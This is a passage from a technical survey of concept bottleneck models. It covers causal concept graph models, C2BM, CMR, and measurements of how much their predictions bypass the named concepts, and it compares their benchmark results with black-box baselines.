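A variable's ancestors are all the variables with a path of arrows leading to it. If "smoker" is not an ancestor of "surcharge", forcing "smoker" to a new value cannot change the surcharge. This ancestor test requires only the graph, and its result holds for every possible x-ray.

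Dominici and colleagues describe the test as a proof that two variables are independent. This holds for interventions, but the variables can still be correlated. Suppose smoking causes both bronchitis and yellow fingers. Neither effect is an ancestor of the other, so forcing one doesn't change the other, yet they will often occur together. Variables can also be correlated because the encoder reads them from the same image.

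The second check, blocking, applies when one variable is an ancestor of the other. To block the influence of smoking on the surcharge, a user fixes all children of "smoker" with do-interventions, then changes "smoker" and checks whether the surcharge changes. In the chain smoker → bronchitis → surcharge, the only child is "bronchitis". Fixing it sets the weights of all arrows into it to zero, so a change in "smoker" cannot reach the surcharge. The remaining effect is therefore guaranteed to be zero, and the experiments measured exactly zero. A plain bottleneck has no such guarantee because it connects every concept directly to the answer.

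A user can also ask what the surcharge would have been had this person not smoked. The model answers in three steps that come from standard causal theory:

1. Abduction: find the background factors of this particular case. The Causal CGM does so by running its encoder on the x-ray.
2. Action: apply do(smoker = no).
3. Prediction: recompute the variables that depend on "smoker", leaving the latent factors unchanged.

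In the textbook version, abduction means inferring background factors that fit what actually happened. The encoder uses only the image, so the counterfactual starts from what the model predicted, even if that prediction was wrong. The image also stays the same in the third step, so the model recomputes the surcharge from a smoker's x-ray, even though the person might have had a different x-ray if they had never smoked.

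In one example from the CelebA photos, the model predicted that a smiling person wore no lipstick and was not attractive. When the experimenters forced "wearing lipstick" to yes, the predictions for "attractive" and "heavy makeup" also changed to yes. This shows a user that the model infers attractiveness from lipstick, which is the kind of dependence an auditor would look for.

The same example suggests some caution about the logic rules that Dominici and colleagues print for each variable. They derived each rule from the model's most frequent prediction in the training data for every combination of parent values, and they warn that "exogenous information may alter predictions for particular instances". The lipstick example is consistent with the version of the model that received its graph from a discovery algorithm. In that version's rules, "makeup" is enough to predict wavy hair, but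 the prediction remained "not wavy hair" when the experimenters also forced "makeup" to yes. If the example does come from that version, the latent factors overrode the printed rule.

### Transparent to the user, wrong about the world

A Causal CGM is causally transparent, but Dominici and colleagues do not claim that it is also causally reliable. They give the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then predicts heart attacks from smoking. The first arrow reverses cause and effect, but the model may still predict well, and a user can still see how it works.

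The same thing happened in the experiments with coloured shapes. The experimenters had built three rules into the data: hearts on the right are large, hearts at the top are red, and the answer is yes for objects that are both large and red. A causal discovery algorithm recovered this structure from the labels. The model that learned its own graph found the correct rule for the answer, but derived shape from size and colour from shape. It was about as accurate as the version that used the recovered graph, so accuracy alone would not have revealed which graph was right.

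The two versions of the model come from the same face-photo data, but the printed rules of the first derive attractiveness from lipstick, while those of the second derive lipstick from attractiveness. Forcing lipstick to yes can therefore change the prediction for attractiveness in the first version but not in the second.

Dominici and colleagues accept that training on the same data can produce different graphs. They argue that this does not matter for transparency, because a neural network has no single correct way to reason. Users can inspect several trained models and keep the fairest. A model that does not reproduce the world's biases may even be preferable to one that does.

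This is a good argument if the aim is to audit a model. It does not help a doctor who wants to know what would happen to a patient, because the graph can describe the model's reasoning correctly and still be wrong about the disease. The graph needs evidence from outside the model to support such a decision. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also builds relations between concepts into a network, but explicitly makes no causal assumptions and uses causality only "as a guiding analogy". De Felice and colleagues object that Causal CGMs capture associations, which leaves them open to spurious correlations in the data, and propose C2BM to try to avoid this.

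### Building a graph from data and literature

C2BM needs its graph before training starts. Experts can provide it, or an automated pipeline can build it from labelled data and written sources. If the data has no concept labels, as with one chest x-ray dataset in the experiments, a language model proposes the concepts and a second model, trained on images and text, labels the images with those concepts.

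The pipeline first runs Greedy Equivalence Search, a causal discovery algorithm. The algorithm starts with no links and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a score of how well the graph fits the data. When no addition improves the score, it removes links in the same way.

Observational data is often not enough to determine which way a link points. Suppose smoking causes bronchitis and bronchitis causes coughing. Smoking and coughing are then correlated, but the correlation disappears among people with the same bronchitis status. The data would show the same pattern if coughing caused bronchitis and bronchitis caused smoking, or if bronchitis caused both smoking and coughing. In such cases, the algorithm reports a link without a direction.

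The pipeline then uses a language model to classify each undirected link. The options are that changing the first variable changes the second, that changing the second changes the first, or that neither affects the other, in which case the pipeline deletes the link. The pipeline searches the web and paper abstracts and adds the five most relevant passages to the question. It queries the model ten times and takes the most frequent answer. It does not use the model to add links that the algorithm missed or to recheck links that already have a direction.

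De Felice and colleagues tested the pipeline on data they sampled from published networks whose true arrows are known. An error is a missing, extra, reversed or undirected arrow, so a graph can have more errors than the true graph has arrows.

| Network | True arrows | Errors in a plain bottleneck | Errors after discovery | Errors after the language-model step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
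| Sachs (signals in human cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Insurance (car insurance risks) | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Hailfinder (hail forecasts) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

All the learned graphs are much closer to the true graphs than a plain bottleneck is. Most of the improvement comes from the discovery algorithm. The language model helps a lot on Sachs, a little on three other networks and not at all on Hailfinder.

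The discovery algorithm evidently found all 17 links on Sachs but left every one undirected, which counted as 17 errors. This can be inferred from a second score in the paper, which adds 1/5 of a point for a correct link without a direction, 1/4 for a missing arrow and 1/3 for a reversed one. After discovery the score was 3.4, or 17 × 1/5. After the language-model step there were seven errors and a score of 1.83. Since the language model can only direct or delete links, these numbers imply that it directed ten links correctly, reversed one and deleted six real ones (1/3 + 6/4 ≈ 1.83).

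The pipeline also relied on documents supplied by the experimenters, including the paper the Sachs network is named after, because little about the Sachs variables was available online. Without retrieved passages, the language model (GPT-4o) left 12 errors instead of 7. The result shows that the pipeline can turn published findings into a graph, but it is weak evidence that the pipeline would work where the findings do not exist yet. A newer model, GPT-5, reduced the errors on Sachs to about three but made no difference on Hailfinder.

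A language model cannot replace the discovery algorithm. When it had to judge every pair of variables in the Insurance network without retrieved passages, it made 351 errors, compared with 19 for the algorithm. But the algorithm needs plenty of data. The full pipeline made 18 errors on Insurance with 10,000 samples and 47 with only 100.

"Causally reliable" is therefore a matter of degree. The tests also used simulated data in which the experimenters knew and labelled every variable. The photographs of faces and birds have no true graph to compare against. De Felice and colleagues note that biased data or sources can make the graph less reliable. They leave to future work the problem of hidden common causes, which can make two unrelated variables look linked.

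### When the image sets the weights

C2BM computes a latent vector from the image for every variable. It predicts variables without parents directly from these vectors. Every other variable is a weighted sum of its parents,

Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ(x) · Vⱼ

where the sum runs over the parents of variable i. A separate network for each variable sets the weights θ, using that variable's latent vector. Since the latent vector comes from the image x, the weights can differ from one image to the next. A final function converts the sum into a probability, which the example below leaves out.

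The formula is easy to read for any single image. If breathlessness gets a weight of 2 from bronchitis and −5 from another lung condition, a user can see which one decided the prediction. Because the weights change from image to image, C2BM can represent complicated relationships that a fixed weighted sum cannot, much as a series of short straight lines can approximate a curve.

They also limit what blocking can guarantee. In the insurer's model, smoking affects the surcharge only through bronchitis, so the surcharge is θ(x) · bronchitis. A user fixes bronchitis at 0.5 and changes "smoker" for two patients whose x-rays produce different weights:

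| Patient | Weight on bronchitis | Surcharge with "smoker" set to no | Surcharge with "smoker" set to yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Blocking succeeds, because changing "smoker" does not change either patient's surcharge. Yet patient A pays more than twice as much as patient B for the same bronchitis score. If the x-rays reveal who smokes, the network that sets the weights may have given A the higher weight because A smokes. Smoking would then affect the surcharge by a path missing from the graph, and the check would not detect it.

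This example is inferred from the published equations. De Felice and colleagues do not report such a case, but training could well produce one. If smokers in the training data paid more than non-smokers with the same bronchitis, the model would fit the data better by giving smokers a higher weight, and the graph has no arrow that could represent the difference instead.

A Causal CGM can have the same problem, although it passes on the information differently. Setting "bronchitis" to yes makes the model use the vector c⁺, which still comes from the patient's own x-ray and may reveal whether they smoke. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) makes this point about embedding-based models in general, where an intervention swaps one input-dependent vector for another "without destroying leakage".

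In textbook causal models, the background factors of different variables are usually independent, so blocking every path from smoking to the surcharge also removes the correlation between them. Neither C2BM nor the Causal CGM guarantees this independence, because all latent factors come from the same image. The factor for "surcharge" can contain the same evidence of smoking as the factor for "smoker".

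Both papers mostly present the latent factors as a strength. Dominici and colleagues describe them as uninterpretable information, such as noise or, in an image, the background, lighting and position of objects. They modelled the factors on concept embeddings to avoid an information bottleneck that might reduce accuracy. De Felice and colleagues write that the factors carry "residual information from the input" and so keep the model accurate when there are few concepts. They list as one limitation that the factors may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, but they do not list that the factors can bypass a block.

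De Felice and colleagues also do not claim to find the true equations behind the data. In their view, the graph and a good approximation of the outcomes are enough to compute reliable interventions. But the approximation may be good only for concept values that match the image. If an x-ray clearly shows bronchitis, training only has to find a weight that gives the right surcharge when bronchitis is close to 1. If bronchitis is then forced to 0.5, the shape of the equation determines the surcharge, and there may be no patient in the data who shows whether it is right. Training includes random interventions, but these appear to insert true labels, so they would not help.

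Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, are more explicit about the scope of such results. They state that every effect they measure is a concept's effect on the output within the model, not an effect of the input. Their design also represents concepts by vectors, but they train the vector of an absent concept towards zero, which leaves it little room to carry other information. In a Causal CGM, an absent concept still passes on c⁻, which can carry as much information as c⁺.

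### A universality proof that holds for any graph

De Felice and colleagues prove that C2BM is a universal approximator "regardless of the underlying causal graph". In other words, it can match any neural network's predictions for any variable, whichever arrows the graph contains. The proof goes through the graph from its starting points:

- A variable without parents is the output of a neural network that reads the image, so it can be any function of the image.
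- A variable with one parent is that parent's value times a weight. The weight can be any function of the image, so the product can be as well.
- If there are several parents, the model can set all weights but one to zero, which leaves the case of a single parent.
- The same argument then applies to the next variables along the arrows.

In the insurer's model, a bronchitis value of 0.5 can produce any surcharge s if the weight is 2s. The same is true of any parent value except exactly zero. The model could therefore copy a black box that charges people for smoking, even though the model's graph has no direct arrow from "smoker" to "surcharge".

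The graph restricts only how the surcharge responds when someone changes a concept while the x-ray stays the same. The model can still assign any surcharge to any x-ray. Unlike a CMR whose rules allow any answer, C2BM keeps its guarantees, because the ancestor test and blocking work for every choice of weights. For the same reason, passing these checks does not show whether the image reveals the blocked concept to the model by another path.

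The theorem also means that a model can be accurate with a wrong graph. De Felice and colleagues confirmed this by reversing, adding and removing arrows at random. On Insurance, accuracy was 67.2 percent whether they altered 5 percent of the arrows or all of them. On Hailfinder, it fell from 74.0 to 72.4 percent, which is within the margin of error. They reasonably interpret these results as robustness to mistakes in the graph. In another experiment, however, they take similar accuracy with the learned and true graphs as a sign that the learned graph is good, which doesn't follow if a scrambled graph does about as well.

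### Removing the image from the last step

A stricter design would compute the answer from the concepts alone. In *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2026) use a neural network only to predict the concepts. They convert the causal graph into a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that calculates probabilities and the effects of do-interventions exactly. The circuit's parameters are the same for every input. In the insurer's example, once a user fixes bronchitis, the circuit returns the same surcharge for every patient, including A and B.

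Chen and Zhao assume that the concept set is complete, that the causal graph is available, and that there are no hidden common causes. If the concept set is incomplete, the accuracy ceiling returns. The circuit can become exponentially large in the worst case, although calculations are fast once it is built.

Even under these assumptions, part of the calculation is approximate. When a user changes one concept, the model has to update the others using both the change and the image. An exact update would require knowing how the image would have looked after the change, which neither the network nor the circuit can determine. Chen and Zhao therefore combine the network's estimate, which uses the image but ignores the change's effect on other concepts, with the circuit's estimate, which includes that effect but ignores the image. They weight the two estimates using a number between 0 and 1, chosen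 by testing on held-out data. When the test images differ from the training images, they instead give the circuit's estimate a fixed weight of 0.9.

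## Benchmark comparisons with black boxes

CMR, the Causal CGM and C2BM are all claimed to lose little or no accuracy by making their reasoning checkable. The evidence is a set of tables comparing each model with a black box on the same tasks. The black box is usually more accurate, mostly by less than four percentage points, though the concept-based models do better in a few cases. How much these gaps mean depends on details missing from the headline numbers, such as whether the black box was also trained on the concept labels.

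### Claims of parity in 2020 and 2022

Koh and colleagues reported in 2020 that bottlenecks were competitive on their two tasks. They scored the knee models by root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and the true grade, and the bird models by how often they named the wrong species. The table converts the bird models' error rates into accuracy.

| Model | Knees: error in grades (lower is better) | Birds: accuracy (%) |
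|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 76.0 |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 75.7 |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 80.1 |
| Black box | 0.441 | 82.5 |
| Black box that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 83.8 |

The joint bottleneck beats the ordinary black box on knees and trails it by 2.4 points on birds. The last row gives a stricter comparison, with a black box that was also trained to predict the concepts. It had the same labels as the bottleneck but did not have to base its answer on them. Against this baseline, the bottleneck trails by 3.7 points on birds, and its lead on knees shrinks to 0.007, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the bottleneck's advantage on knees therefore probably came from the additional labels. Koh and colleagues also found that the knee bottleneck could match the standard model with many fewer training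 x-rays.

By 2022 the claim also covered incomplete concept sets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a CelebA task with 256 classes and only six yes-or-no concepts. These concepts have 64 possible combinations, so a task predictor that receives nothing else can predict at most 64 of the classes. Their concept embedding model nevertheless beat a network of the same capacity, trained without concept labels, by an average of 5 percent over five runs. They credit the labels for the difference, so the result compares training data as much as model design.

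### What the score measures

Dominici and colleagues compared the Causal CGM with the stricter kind of baseline, a black box that predicts the answer and all the concepts together. Checkmark is a synthetic dataset with three numbers per case, and dSprites contains images of coloured shapes. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Black box | Plain bottleneck | Causal CGM, learned graph | Gap to black box | Causal CGM, graph from discovery algorithm |
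|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmark | 90.15 | 90.34 | 88.24 | −1.91 | 89.43 |
| dSprites | 99.53 | 99.55 | 99.44 | −0.09 | 99.40 |
| CelebA | 79.55 | 79.00 | 78.23 | −1.32 | 78.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.85 | 92.17 | 93.32 | −1.53 | not run |

Dominici and colleagues conclude that their model matches black boxes, and give "within one percentage point" as an example of competitive performance. Three of the four gaps are larger than that. Supplying a graph from the discovery algorithm reduces the Checkmark gap to 0.72 points, but the CelebA gap is still 1.13. Chance could explain part of the Checkmark gap, since scores varied by more than a point between runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps on CelebA and CIFAR-10, where scores varied little between runs.

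Losses of one or two points would be small if the score measured only the accuracy of the answer, but it averages over all variables. The CelebA model has eleven concepts and one answer, so if such a model got the answer wrong 12 percentage points more often and predicted every concept as well as before, its score would fall by only one point. The CIFAR-10 model has more than a hundred concepts, so the answer hardly affects its score. The table is good evidence that a causal graph does little harm to the predictions on average, but it can't show how well the model does the task that a user would want it for.

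Average accuracy over many concepts is also easy to inflate when most concepts are absent from most images, because a model can score well by predicting "absent". In a CUB example from *Clarity*, two models predicted 87.1 and 90.2 percent of the attributes correctly. But only 18 percent of the attributes that the first model predicted as present were actually present, compared with 54 percent for the second.

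Scores on the same dataset are not necessarily comparable either, because papers measure different things. On CelebA, the black box in the Causal CGM paper scores 79.55 percent, averaged over twelve attributes. The one in the CMR paper scores 65.33 percent, which is the share of photos for which it correctly predicts all three attributes (wavy hair, black hair and being male). The one in the C2BM paper scores 74.97 percent at predicting whether the mouth is slightly open. A two-point gap on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how large the gap will be on another.

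### Who received the concept labels

Debot and colleagues compared their model, CMR, with a deep network that had no concepts, over three runs. Scores are percentages of correct predictions, except for CUB, where the score is the area under the curve (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect). The "best plain bottleneck" is the highest score among four task predictors: a linear layer, a small neural network, a decision tree and boosted trees.

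| Task | Black box | Best plain bottleneck | CMR | CMR's gap to black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Addition | 83.26 | 97.41 | 97.25 | +13.99 |
| MNIST-Addition without concepts for 0 and 1 | 83.26 | 77.63 | 94.65 | +11.39 |
| Coloured digits, odd or even | 99.19 | 99.44 | 99.12 | −0.07 |
| CelebA | 65.33 | 50.39 | 63.17 | −2.16 |
| CUB | 64.07 | 62.97 | 60.07 | −4.00 |
| CEBaB | 88.67 | 83.80 | 85.14 | −3.53 |

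CMR's 14-point lead over the black box on MNIST-Addition is the most striking result here but one of the least informative, because CMR was also trained on labels for the individual digits, while the black box had only pairs of images and their sums. A plain bottleneck with the same digit labels did just as well as CMR, so the lead does not come from the rules. The black box's average is also very uncertain. It has a standard error of 8.71 points, a measure of how far an average over so few runs may be off. Two runs near 92 percent and one near 66 would give about the same average and standard error.

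Concept labels can also be used to train a black box, as Koh and colleagues did. A fair test of how much accuracy interpretability loses would therefore give both models the same labels. Among the CMR experiments, the one on CEBaB comes closest. Debot and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on both the concept labels and the task labels. All the models then worked from BERT's output, so the black box could benefit indirectly from the concept labels. It beat CMR by 3.53 points, more than seven times the standard error of that difference.

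Across the papers, concept-based models clearly beat black boxes only when the black boxes had no concept labels. This happened on MNIST-Addition, on CelebA in 2022 and on the knee x-rays. Black boxes with concept labels did better than the concept-based models on birds, CEBaB and three of the four Causal CGM datasets, and about as well on the knee x-rays and dSprites.

The CUB result has a different weakness. Its black box scored 64 where guessing scores 50, which makes it a poor standard for comparison, especially since Koh and colleagues' black box identified the correct species out of 200 more than 80% of the time. It is also unclear what accuracy on CUB depends on. Debot and colleagues trained every model on the output of ResNet-18, a small image network they did not adapt to birds, rather than on the photos themselves, and they used no validation data to choose when to stop training.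 CMR also scored lower on CUB than a plain bottleneck with boosted trees.

### Tasks on which every design does equally well

De Felice and colleagues report the widest range of tasks. Their black box predicts only the answer, while the other models also learn the concepts. The first five datasets are samples from published causal networks. "Reduced" means the experimenters removed some concepts. Scores are task accuracy over five runs.

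| Task | Black box | Linear bottleneck | C2BM | C2BM's gap to black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 71.0 | 71.2 | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Sachs | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.3 | −0.5 |
| Insurance | 66.8 | 67.1 | 66.4 | −0.4 |
| Alarm | 62.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 | −0.3 |
| Hailfinder | 72.0 | 72.2 | 74.1 | +2.1 |
| Coloured digits | 91.2 | 93.9 | 94.2 | +2.9 |
| CelebA | 75.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 | −0.2 |
| CUB, custom version | 60.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | −2.2 |
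| Chest x-rays (collapsed lung) | 80.0 | 76.6 | 80.5 | +0.5 |
| Asia, reduced | 71.0 | 56.0 | 70.8 | −0.2 |
| Alarm, reduced | 62.8 | 52.7 | 60.5 | −2.3 |

C2BM is within about half a point of the black box on seven of the eleven tasks. On the five full causal networks, however, the linear bottleneck also comes within 0.4 points of the black box. These tasks are saturated, in that the models have apparently learned all they can from the data and the remaining errors come from chance events in the simulation. A design that loses accuracy on harder problems would therefore show no loss here. Saturation also helps explain why C2BM did about as well on Insurance when the experimenters scrambled its graph.

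The five rows where the linear bottleneck falls behind the black box are more informative, because they show that a loss is possible. C2BM recovers almost all of the loss on CelebA, the chest x-rays and reduced Asia, about three quarters on reduced Alarm, and less than half on CUB. On coloured digits, all the concept-based models beat the black box by more than two points, again probably because of the concept labels.

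For CelebA, the chest x-rays and the reduced networks, a concept embedding model without a causal graph also came close to the black box's accuracy, so the graph does not account for the recovered accuracy. Both designs compute vectors or weights from the input and pass them to later steps.

### Accuracy as concepts disappear

As expected, plain bottlenecks lose accuracy on the reduced datasets, where the concept set is incomplete. Even when the task predictor was a neural network instead of a linear layer, accuracy fell from 71.2 to 58.6 percent on Asia and from 62.3 to 52.8 percent on Alarm.

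CMR, by contrast, stayed accurate in Debot and colleagues' CelebA experiment even with a single concept, while the plain bottlenecks became much less accurate. On MNIST-Addition, removing the concepts for 0 and 1 lowered CMR's accuracy by less than three points.

Dominici and colleagues ran the most extreme version of this test, using synthetic tabular data to control how many of the relevant concepts a model received. The Causal CGM was 85.0 percent accurate with all of them and 85.5 percent accurate with a tenth of them. Plain bottlenecks lost accuracy as concepts were removed, but black boxes and concept embedding models did not.

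The papers present this robustness as an advantage, which it is for someone who has few concept labels and needs accurate predictions. But it is more of a concern for someone who wants the concepts to explain the predictions. A model that does equally well after losing nine tenths of its relevant concepts must be able to get the information they held from the rest of the input, and anyone relying on the concepts as explanations needs to know how much it does so.

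One small experiment separates the two sources of accuracy in CMR. Debot and colleagues trained a decision tree on six of the CEBaB concepts, copied its rules into CMR's rulebook and did not let CMR learn any others. CMR was still more accurate than the tree. They attribute the difference to the rule selector, which also reads the input.

### Improving accuracy inside the bottleneck

Several methods from 2026 try to gain accuracy without giving the prediction another source of information. In one, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, training a bottleneck model to imitate a black box.

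Both start from the same backbone, a pretrained image network that stays fixed and turns each photo into an embedding. The teacher is a linear probe, a single linear layer from the embedding to the classes. In the student, a small network with one non-linear step first maps the embedding to concept scores. A language model proposed the concepts, and a vision-language model, which rates how well a phrase fits an image, supplied the target scores. A linear layer then turns the concept scores into class scores. To train it, they minimise

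L = α · (classification error + penalty on the weights) + β · (disagreement with the teacher)

where α and β set the balance. The last term compares the scores that student and teacher give to every class. Suppose a photo shows a husky and the teacher gives "husky" 70 percent and "malamute" 25. The label tells the student only that the answer is "husky", while the teacher's scores also tell it that "malamute" was a near miss. The method softens both sets of scores first so that such runners-up count for more. Once training is over the teacher is no longer needed, so distillation adds no sidechannel.

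The tests used Places365, which has 365 types of scene, and 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. Accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| Model | ImageNet100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 82.27 | 33.64 |
| Bottleneck with distillation | 85.47 | 35.44 |
| Linear probe (the teacher) | 91.30 | 47.33 |

Distillation removes about a third of the accuracy gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365. The remaining gap on Places365 is 12 points, far larger than the gaps on smaller tasks. This is consistent with an accuracy ceiling that a better training signal cannot raise.

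Tapli and colleagues could have reported a much smaller gap by omitting the non-linear step. Without it, their distilled bottleneck reached 90.37 percent on ImageNet100, within a point of the teacher. But two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so that version can reproduce a linear probe regardless of what its concepts are called. It scored above 85 percent even when the concepts were random strings of letters. The non-linear version lost roughly 25 points with random strings, which shows that its concepts matter. It still reached about 60 percent, where guessing would get 1 percent, so a good part of its performance does not depend on meaningful concepts.

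Sparsity is another approach. The models in *Clarity* learn a switch for each concept and use only the concepts that are switched on for a given photo. The aim is a short explanation that a person can read, at little cost in accuracy. The paper has no black-box baseline, but it does show how accuracy and correct concepts compete. These are two of its models for CUB, which has 312 attributes:

| How the model scores concepts | Accuracy | Concepts in use per photo | Share of those that the photo really shows |
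|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, no concept labels | 83.2% | about 51 | 15% |
| Predictor trained on human labels | 77.5% | about 11 | 54% |

The more accurate model lists about fifty attributes for each bird, most of them wrong according to the annotations. The other model is 5.7 points less accurate, but its list is a fifth as long and about half right. On SUN, a dataset of scenes, the accuracy gap was 8.7 points. The two models differ in several ways, so these gaps don't measure the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability exactly, but they suggest that interpretability can still reduce accuracy even when a bottleneck's headline accuracy looks good. The switches also respond directly to the image embedding, so the pattern of which concepts are on could itself carry information about the species.

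*AnyBottle* looks for a small set of concepts that lets a bottleneck reproduce a black box. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The patterns have no names yet. Selection then proceeds in rounds:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible with a weighted sum of the patterns chosen so far. What the sum fails to explain is the residual, R.
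2. Take the inputs with the largest residuals and find the parts of them that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
3. Among the patterns that are active in those parts, choose the one that best matches the residual. The score for pattern j is ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists how active the pattern is on each input.
4. Retrain the bottleneck with the new pattern and repeat.

A skin-lesion model might already have patterns for colour and size but still give different predictions from its teacher on lesions with ragged edges. The next round would tend to pick a pattern that responds to such edges. At the end, the model trains on randomly shortened versions of its concept list, so that it can classify easy cases from the first few concepts and use more for hard ones.

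The paper's introduction claims that *AnyBottle* matches or exceeds its teacher, while the abstract describes the method only as "close to the black-box reference". Either result would be better than distillation alone achieved, but the tasks are smaller. Five of the six image datasets have at most twenty classes, and the sixth has 102. One condition for ending the search is a small enough accuracy gap to the teacher, so the method is designed to stop near parity where it can. It may sacrifice some interpretability to get there, because it chooses patterns for how well they explain the teacher and names them afterwards, with no guarantee that a pattern corresponds to a property a person would recognize. The paper recommends that a human check the names.

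### Backbones and the scale of ImageNet

Most of these comparisons use small or old image networks. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, both published in 2016, and the CMR experiments on faces and birds used ResNet-18 without fine-tuning. When the backbone stays fixed, the comparison tests only the last few layers. It measures how much accuracy is lost by adding a bottleneck to that backbone, and the loss may differ with a better one.

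Tapli and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100 by combining four backbones with four vision-language models. All the bottlenecks have the non-linear step.

| Backbone | Linear probe | Bottleneck with SAIL | with FLAIR | with CLIP | with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30 | 85.56 | 87.00 | 89.16 | 90.12 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 89.28 | 89.68 | 92.22 | 91.74 |
| Franca | 94.10 | 88.40 | 90.08 | 93.66 | 93.68 |
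| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 93.56 | 93.84 | 95.84 | 96.14 |

The bottleneck trails the probe by between less than half a point and almost six points. This gap depends at least as much on the model that supplies the concept scores as on the backbone. With the Perception Encoder and SigLIP, the gap is 0.42 points, the best result for a non-linear bottleneck in the paper.

There is reason to be cautious about the smallest accuracy gaps. Tapli and colleagues report the random-string test only for ResNet-50 with SAIL, the combination with the largest gap. Their second check measures how strongly an image's concept scores concentrate on a few concepts. A value of 4.6 means that the 100 highest-scoring concepts all count equally, and lower values mean more concentration. On ImageNet100 with SAIL, relevant concepts got 3.66 and terms from Roman law got 4.50. With CLIP, the two values were 4.479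 and 4.480. CLIP's scores generally lie close together, so this does not prove that its concepts are meaningless, but the check provides no evidence that they are meaningful in the cases where the accuracy gap nearly vanishes.

Tapli and colleagues also trained a bottleneck on the full 1,000-class ImageNet and reached 81.56 percent accuracy. They compare this with two earlier bottlenecks, LaBo at 83.97 percent and the Label-Free CBM at 71.95 percent, but not with a black box on the same backbone. The result therefore shows that bottlenecks can work at this scale, but doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose.

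A black-box score from another paper would not replace a missing baseline, because differences between backbones can be larger than the effect of the bottleneck. On Places365, the bottleneck scored twelve points below the linear probe when both used ResNet-50, but with the Perception Encoder it reached 54.64 percent, about seven points above that same probe.

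## Measurements of how much the prediction bypasses the concepts

Measuring how heavily models such as CMR, C2BM and the Causal CGM depend on information outside their concepts requires tests beyond benchmark scores. One test switches off every path around the concepts and counts how many answers change. Another searches the concept scores for information that the concept names do not cover.

### Switching off the sidechannel

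Debot and Marra treat all concept-based models with a sidechannel as versions of one probabilistic model. A concept encoder produces the concepts c, a second network produces the sidechannel z, and a task predictor uses both:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all values of c and z. In a residual model, the simplest case, z is a set of unnamed neurons alongside the concept scores. Other designs fit the same formula with a different z.

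| Design | What the sidechannel carries | How the model computes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | unnamed neurons | neural network |
| Linear residual model | unnamed neurons | weighted sum |
| Concept embedding model | two vectors per concept | neural network |
| Hybrid post-hoc bottleneck | a single score | readable predictor on the concepts, plus the score |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | a rule generated for the input | logic |
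| CMR | a choice of rule from a fixed rulebook | logic |

By the same definition, the weights that C2BM computes from the image are a sidechannel too.

Each of these models can run in default mode, which is normal use, or in bottleneck mode. In bottleneck mode, z follows a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, so the answer can depend on the input only through the concepts. In a concept embedding model, all x-rays then share one pair of vectors for "bone spurs", and only the probability of spurs differs from one x-ray to another. In CMR, the selector can no longer pick a rule based on the x-ray, so the model applies every rule in its rulebook and answers yes if any of them holds.

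The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer. If 850 of 1,000 x-rays get the same grade in both modes, the score is 85 percent.

A difference in accuracy limits the score, because two sets of answers that differ in accuracy by ten points must disagree on at least ten percent of the inputs. If the concepts limit any concept-only model to 80 percent accuracy, as in the invented knee example, and a model with a sidechannel reaches 90, its independence score can be at most 90 percent. Equal accuracy does not guarantee a high score, since the two modes can still make different mistakes.

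Debot and Marra estimate the score on a test set of n cases and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error:

P(|estimate − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The paper's example gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 58 to 62 percent for a score of 60 percent on 1,000 cases, which is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side of the bound to 0.05 gives ε = 0.043, so the interval runs from about 55.7 to 64.3 percent. An interval of plus or minus two points would take about 4,600 cases.

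A high score can also mislead if nearly all cases have the same answer. For a rare disease, a model that always predicts "no" in bottleneck mode will usually agree with its default mode, even though it has learned nothing from the concepts. Debot and Marra avoid this on MNIST-Addition by counting two predictions as equal only if they match for every possible sum.

### Readable inputs and readable functions

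Debot and Marra separate two properties that are often both called interpretability. A model has representation interpretability to the extent that its answers come only from units with a human meaning, which in these models are the concepts. It has functional interpretability if a person can follow the function that turns its units into an answer, such as a weighted sum or a short rule. A model can have just one of these properties. For example, a neural network that takes only concepts as input has representation interpretability, while a weighted sum that takes one unnamed neuron as input has only functional interpretability.

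The two can pull against each other even when the concepts are complete. In the task of saying yes when exactly one of two concepts holds, which logicians call XOR, a weighted sum fails on at least one of the four combinations. With a sidechannel of two neurons, it can get all four right:

| c₁ | c₂ | Neuron 1: c₁ without c₂ | Neuron 2: c₂ without c₁ | Sum of the neurons | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
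| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

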